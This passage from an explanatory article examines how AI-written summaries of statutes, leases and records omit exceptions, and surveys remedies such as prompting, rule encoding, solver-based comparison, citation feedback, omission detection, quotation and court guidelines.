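The advice was already a summary. Mitchell tries to give "the shortest, cleanest generalizations of the rules that work" for the client's decision, and he considers choosing how general to be one of the most important parts of the job. In the post's example, from copyright, the rule that authors own the rights in their works is a fair statement of the law but a dangerous one for a client in business, where the rights usually end up with the employer or customer. That second rule also has exceptions, because only certain kinds of commissioned work count as "work made for hire".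 Some creators can also end old deals after 35 years, a right that is trivial for some clients but decisive for others.

New lawyers tend to include every exception they know, which wastes the client's time and money. Mitchell argues that clients who use chatbots make the opposite mistake, because pressure for shorter texts pushes every summary towards fewer details. Mitchell's post draws on one lawyer's experience and doesn't count lost exceptions, but it explains why a missing exception isn't always an error.

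It also suggests a test: could the omitted exception apply to this reader and change what they should do? The tenant described earlier, who rents an ordinary flat and owes nothing, is the easy case. When the reader has disclosed less, a summary can leave out less:

| What the tenant has told the summariser | Exception for holiday lets | Exception for rent and notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep | Keep |
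| "I rent an ordinary flat" | Can go | Keep |
| "I owe no rent" | Keep | Can go |
| "I rent an ordinary flat and owe no rent" | Can go | Can go |

By this test, Le's Vietnamese explanations should have included the missing exceptions, because the models were told only that the reader was a layperson.

The test should also cover exceptions that may apply later. A tenant who owes nothing today may fall behind next month, so a summary of a lease at signing should keep the rent exception, even if a summary at the end of the tenancy could drop it. But "could apply" can't include every imaginable future, or summaries could never drop any exception. The 35-year right could matter to a young illustrator one day, but it need not delay a decision about this week's contract.

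A lawyer can ask for the missing facts before deciding what to leave out. A chatbot could ask too, but if it writes the summary without asking, it has to guess. Preliminary interviews by Huang and colleagues suggest that guessing is risky because readers want different things. Of 20 people reading terms of service, 11 wanted to know about data collection, 8 about intellectual property and only 3 about arbitration and liability. Half of the 20 said their priorities depended on how they would use the service and what they valued. A summary based on what most readers want would leave out the terms that matter most to a few.

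Summarising a lawyer's advice with a chatbot is riskier in one respect than summarising the statute. The lawyer has already removed the exceptions that don't concern the client, so any exception the chatbot drops is more likely to matter than one picked at random from the statute.

### Whether readers notice

None of these legal studies tested whether readers notice when a summary leaves out an exception, but the indirect evidence isn't reassuring. In Guidroz and colleagues' trial, people who read the simplified legal texts were significantly more confident in their answers, although the gain in correct answers was small and uncertain. The researchers warn that confidence is a poor guide to comprehension.

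Mitchell sees a similar problem from the lawyer's side. A client reads a chatbot's summary and carries on the conversation, and the lawyer discovers that the client had not been following as closely as it seemed only when the client misunderstands a later message. A consumer who reads a summary of a phone contract has no such conversation, and may learn of a missing term only when the company enforces it.

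### Evidence from health and search

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people understood AI-written summaries of medical research less well than human-written ones but rated the two similarly. If the same is true of legal summaries, readers' ratings won't reveal that a summary has left out an exception.

Chan and colleagues' own experiment had a more favourable result. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. They then asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 questions about three other reviews, and it wrote them a tailored summary of each. They understood the tailored summaries better and rated them more highly. But they always read the tailored summaries second, and the chat gave them extra time with the material, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement. In separate tests of five models,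 personalisation could also make the models invent more content and reinforce readers' biases more.

Summaries can change opinions as well as knowledge. In the preregistered experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards whichever side the summary stressed. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no statistically significant effect on either.

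The summaries about benefits had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew less about the topic or trusted AI more. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar law may well fit both descriptions. But these summaries were deliberately one-sided, and people's views on a health debate may be easier to change than their beliefs about what a lease requires.

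## What reduces the loss

Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice a missing exception, so most remedies have to be applied before the summary reaches the reader. Developers can change what they ask the model to do, or check its draft against the source. Once the summary is in use, links, quotations and human review can still help catch some of the errors.

### Asking for the exceptions

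The cheapest remedy is a more specific instruction, such as:

> State who has each duty, right or permission. Give every exception with all its conditions. Keep "must", "may", "need not" and "should" as they appear in the source. If there is no room for an exception, say that it exists and where to find it.

The last sentence is included because readers can't tell from the bare deposit rule that anything is missing. Writing "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days (two exceptions apply)" would at least warn the 22 tenants whom the bare rule misleads.

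No study seems to have measured whether telling a model to keep exceptions helps in legal summaries, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed. In a 2025 study, a general instruction to be accurate made the claims in science summaries broader. In a 2026 study, a narrower instruction to match claims to the evidence halved one research agent's overclaiming. But in the test on civil rights lawsuits, the best model missed nearly half of the expert's items even though its prompt listed what to look for. Specific instructions probably work better than general ones, but neither kind is reliable.

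### Writing out the rules first

A model could also list every rule with its conditions, and only then write the summary from the list. Defeasible deontic logic, the notation described earlier, is a strict form of such a list. The deposit provision, this time with holiday lets, becomes three rules and two rankings:

1. Tenancy ended ⇒ obligation to return the deposit within 30 days.
2. Tenancy ended, rent owed, written notice given ⇒ permission not to.
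3. Tenancy ended, holiday let ⇒ permission not to.

Rule 2 beats rule 1, and rule 3 beats rule 1.

Rules 2 and 3 are more specific than rule 1 because each repeats rule 1's premise and adds others. The more specific rule wins, but the person or model writing the encoding has to include that ranking in it.

A program concludes that a landlord has the duty if it finds a supporting rule whose premises are all true, and every opposing rule either has a false premise or is overridden by a stronger rule. For example, a tenant in an ordinary flat owes rent and has been told about the debt only in person. Rule 1 supports the duty. Rule 2 doesn't apply because there was no written notice, and rule 3 doesn't apply because the flat isn't a holiday let, so the landlord has the duty. Once the landlord sends a letter, rule 2 applies and overrides rule 1, so the landlord no longer has the duty.

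If the encoder failed to rank rule 2 above rule 1, the two would block each other and the program would reach neither conclusion. That fault would be visible, whereas nothing in the program would show that rule 2 was missing.

Encoding also requires choices that a reader might not notice. The provision states only that "this section" does not apply to holiday lets. Another law could still set a deadline for them, so the permission in rule 3 is slightly too broad. A careful encoder would write rule 3 to cancel the duty without granting a permission.

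### How accurately models encode rules

Horner and colleagues compared models' encodings with expert ones for 22 short passages on handling complaints, taken from the Australian telecommunications code. The experts' version had 52 rules. With the best prompt and one passage at a time, four models did as follows:

| Model | Rules written | Same conclusion as an expert rule | Same conclusion and conditions |
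|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 51 | 39 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 42 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 |

In this comparison, the four models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions, although an early version of the prompt had produced such an error. They did worse on conditions: of the 44 rules for which o3 had the right conclusion, 8 had conditions that didn't match the experts'. For the other three models, the share was about a quarter. All four models are from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better.

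Some of these mismatches aren't real errors. Each expert rule could match only one of the model's rules, so a model that correctly split a rule in two lost credit. The scoring also marked some models wrong for including a condition that the experts had left out. The code requires a phone company to explain its priorities to a customer who is unhappy with the timeframes or who asks for urgent treatment, but the experts encoded only the first condition.

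Experts also encode the same law differently. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed in meaning on about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. An encoding is therefore one interpretation of the law, and a summary written from it would reflect that interpretation.

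Nobody in the study wrote summaries from the encodings, so their benefit for summaries is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the civil rights lawsuits, where models that filled in a checklist as they read found far more items but also added many wrong ones.

### Comparing encodings by the cases they decide

Two encodings can look alike and still give different answers. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, search for the cases on which they differ. Their method is easy to follow with the deposit provision. Suppose one model encodes the landlord's duty correctly and another loses the notice condition:

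A: not H and not (R and N)

B: not H and not R

A program called a SAT solver, which searches for combinations of true and false values that satisfy a formula, looks for facts that make A and B disagree. They disagree only when the flat is not a holiday let, rent is owed and there was no written notice. A language model then turns that case into a question a lawyer can answer without reading any logic, such as "Ana rents a flat and owes a month's rent. Her landlord mentioned it on the stairs but never put it in writing. Must he return her deposit within 30 days?"

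Vernie and Grabmair had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, encode ten provisions of EU law. Among the 304 pairs of encodings that shared enough concepts to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared more structure did not have noticeably fewer disagreements.

One disagreement concerned an exception in the EU's AI Act. The Act bans some systems that use biometric data, such as facial geometry, to sort people by race, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models interpreted the exception as covering any use by the police, while four others also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. Commentators disagree about this too, and Vernie and Grabmair take no side. A summary that reads "except for law enforcement" would give readers the broader interpretation without telling them it is disputed.

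In another disagreement, Kimi K2.5 mistakenly required both conditions in a consumer law when either was enough, so it found a gym's liability clause fair, while two other models found it unfair.

The method can't find an error that all the encodings share. If every model dropped the notice condition, the solver would report perfect agreement. This is a serious weakness if models tend to lose the same exceptions, as the similar counts in Le's study suggest they might. Each model also received only the article, without the definitions, recitals or guidelines that a lawyer would consult.

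Vernie and Grabmair propose comparing a statute before and after an amendment, but they don't test summaries. A similar comparison should work between a provision and its summary, and the cases it found would describe the readers whom the summary misleads.

### Checking the claims in a draft

After the model writes a draft, a checker can compare each claim with its source and send the results back for revision. Li and colleagues tested this on the Chinese research reports written with statute and case search. In one version, a model revised the reports using feedback only on which citations could not be found. In a second version, the feedback also covered whether the report described each source correctly (fidelity) and whether the source supported the claim (applicability).

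| Average score | Original reports | Existence feedback | All three kinds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.911 | 0.998 | 0.984 |
| Fidelity | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.971 |
| Applicability | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| **Trust** | **0.743** | **0.813** | **0.888** |
| Support | 0.486 | 0.449 | 0.422 |

Existence feedback removed nearly all the untraceable citations but did not improve the descriptions of the real ones. Full feedback also improved the descriptions, and it raised trust by 0.145, compared with 0.070 for existence feedback alone.

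Canada's Social Security Tribunal tells parties to search for a case in legal databases and warns that a case they can't find may not exist, Law360 Canada reports. Qwen DR's report on the family property agreement cited a real judgment but gave the losing argument as the ruling, so this search would not have caught the error.

Trust rose, but support fell from 0.486 to 0.422, so the revised reports contained less legal authority. Some of the improvement presumably came from deleting difficult citations instead of correcting them. The revising model also received feedback on the same three criteria that later determined its score, so an independent lawyer might see a smaller improvement.

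A fidelity check of this kind also starts from what the draft contains. A good one can detect a missing exception to a provision the draft describes, but not a provision the draft leaves out entirely.

### Searching the source for what is missing

To find what a summary omits, a checker has to start from the source. Hospitals urgently need to catch omissions because they now use language models to summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 such summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 fabrications.

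OmitEHR, a system built at Stanford, splits the search into two questions: is a sentence in the record important, and does the summary cover it? It works as follows:

1. The researchers took 5,000 past hospital stays with summaries written by clinicians. A language model labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records according to whether the clinician's summary reflected it.
2. A much smaller model learned from most of these stays to predict which sentences a clinician would include.
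3. For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the record and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks each of the 100 against the AI summary and flags those that the summary doesn't cover.

The separation saves money because the expensive model checks 100 sentences however long the record is. Screening one summary took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 US cents.

Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which system had produced each flag. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 flags as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. When a system used GPT-5-mini to judge importance, at least one clinician confirmed 83 flags and both confirmed 17. So past practice was a better guide to importance than GPT-5-mini's judgment, although the two clinicians often disagreed.

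The test measured how many flags were right, but not how many omissions the system missed. Counting those would have meant reading each record in full, about 580 sentences per stay. The clinicians who reviewed the flags also saw a short AI-written explanation with each one, which may have influenced them. The researchers didn't mix in deliberately false flags to test how readily the clinicians would agree with them.

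### From clinical notes to law

The split between importance and coverage suits legal texts well, but both halves would have to change.

A model can't learn which details are important from past summaries alone. If whoever wrote the leaflets and comparison tables left out exceptions, as the US Labor Department's lawyers did with waivers, a model trained on their work would learn that exceptions are unimportant. An exception matters because it changes the answer for somebody, even if summaries rarely mention it. Lawyers would therefore have to mark the exceptions and conditions in the training texts, or a program would have to rank every one of them highly. Importance also depends on the reader. A hospital summary is for other clinicians, whereas a summary of the deposit provision may be for a landlord, a tenant or a holidaymaker.

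Coverage needs a stricter definition too. OmitEHR gives a sentence a middle label if it supports something in the summary but adds a detail, such as a value or a time, that the summary lacks. It flags only sentences with the lowest label, those unrelated to anything in the summary. If the summary is "Landlords must return deposits within 30 days", the first sentence of the provision supports that claim but adds the exception for rent and notice, so it would probably get the middle label and not be flagged. Only the separate sentence on holiday lets might be flagged.

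A legal version would have to split that first sentence into the duty, the exception and the notice condition, and check each one. It would also have to keep the parts linked, because "unless the landlord has given notice" can't be understood without the rule it limits. A summary that doesn't mention deposits may not need the exceptions to the deposit rule.

### Links and quotations

A summary can link each statement to the clause it is based on, which makes checking faster for readers who want to check. A link did not help Jake Moffatt, whose chatbot reply linked to the page with the correct condition. Links also can't point to a clause that the summary omits. No study seems to have measured whether links help readers find lost exceptions.

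Quoting exceptions word for word gives more protection. It prevents a model from shortening "rent and written notice" to "rent", and software can check that the quoted words appear in the source. That check is essential because AI can make up quotations. Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases* describes a hearing at the Ontario Superior Court that stopped while everyone looked for a quotation from a Court of Appeal decision. AI had made up the quotation, but the decision was real, so a working link to it would not have revealed the problem.

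Quoting exceptions makes summaries longer. The deposit provision has 41 words. The bare rule plus both exceptions in the original wording takes 32, compared with 17 for the paraphrase that keeps everything. Quoting would undo less of the shortening for a long statute with a few exceptions, but an insurance policy made up mostly of exclusions would hardly get shorter.

The original words can also be hard to understand. A tenant who reads "written notice" can't tell that a text message doesn't count, because that rule comes from the judgment in Lowe and Reid. The safest format is probably a plain explanation with the quoted exception directly below it.

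### What courts require

Judges have begun to set rules for their own use of AI. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its guidelines in October 2026. The first edition, from 2024, aimed to raise awareness of risks, while the new one encourages judges to use AI within limits (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

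Individual judges normally don't have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't have to disclose help from a law clerk. But courts must be open about which tools they use, and be ready to explain how they evaluated them and who oversees them. A party may therefore learn that a court has a summarising tool without learning whether the judge relied on it in their case.

Other rules separate supporting work from judging. Canada's Chief Justice, Richard Wagner, told The Canadian Press that AI might summarise documents but should never analyse facts and law to reach a judgment, as Bronskill (2026) reports. Quebec's courts let AI do certain supporting tasks but not replace judges' reasoning, deliberation or assessment of evidence, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The Federal Court's interim principles of 2025, described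 on the legal site Mondaq, let AI help process large volumes of information if a person verifies the results.

The line between summarising evidence and deciding a case is less clear than it looks. Summarising the evidence in Lowe and Reid involves judging whether it matters that the landlord gave notice by text message. An AI summary that includes only "the landlord gave notice" in effect decides the case, and a judge who relied on it would not know that the form of notice was in question.

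A law clerk who prepared such a summary for a judge could cause the same problem. In a survey by the magazine Canadian Lawyer, eleven courts reported that the Council's 2024 guidelines shape their judges' approach to generative AI, but only three had rules for how law clerks can use it.

### What checking costs

Human review is the usual safeguard in these rules, but using it to catch omissions takes a lot of work. A reviewer can check a statement by reading the clause behind it. Making sure that nothing is missing requires reading the whole source, which leaves the reviewer little use for the summary.

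Automatic checks reduce the amount of reading but introduce errors. A clinician using OmitEHR reads the ten sentences it flags instead of about 580, and on average five or six of the ten are ones that at least one clinician would call omissions. Nobody knows how many omissions remain among the unflagged sentences, and a short list can make the search seem finished. Stricter checks also raise more false alarms. Asgari and colleagues found that their longer lists rejected more of the good summaries. Encoding the law by hand is slower still. Horner and colleagues estimate that an experienced coder can encode roughly four or five pages a day.

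Courts may have little time for this. Judges interviewed in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) say filings have become cleaner but longer, and take more work to verify.

Whether a full review is worthwhile depends mostly on how many people will read the summary. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to compare a summary of a tenancy law with the full text. If one tenant has one question, it would be quicker to ask the lawyer directly. But if a housing authority sends the summary to 10,000 tenants, the review takes about one second of the lawyer's time per reader.

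A cheaper option for a tenant with a private summary is to give the model the lease and the facts (an ordinary flat, a month's rent owed, a notice sent by text message), ask which exceptions could apply, and read those clauses in the original. In the insurance tests, strong models from 2026 made few mistakes when they had the full wording and the facts of a claim. Nobody has tested this as a remedy for lost exceptions, and it depends on the tenant mentioning the relevant facts, such as that the notice came by text.
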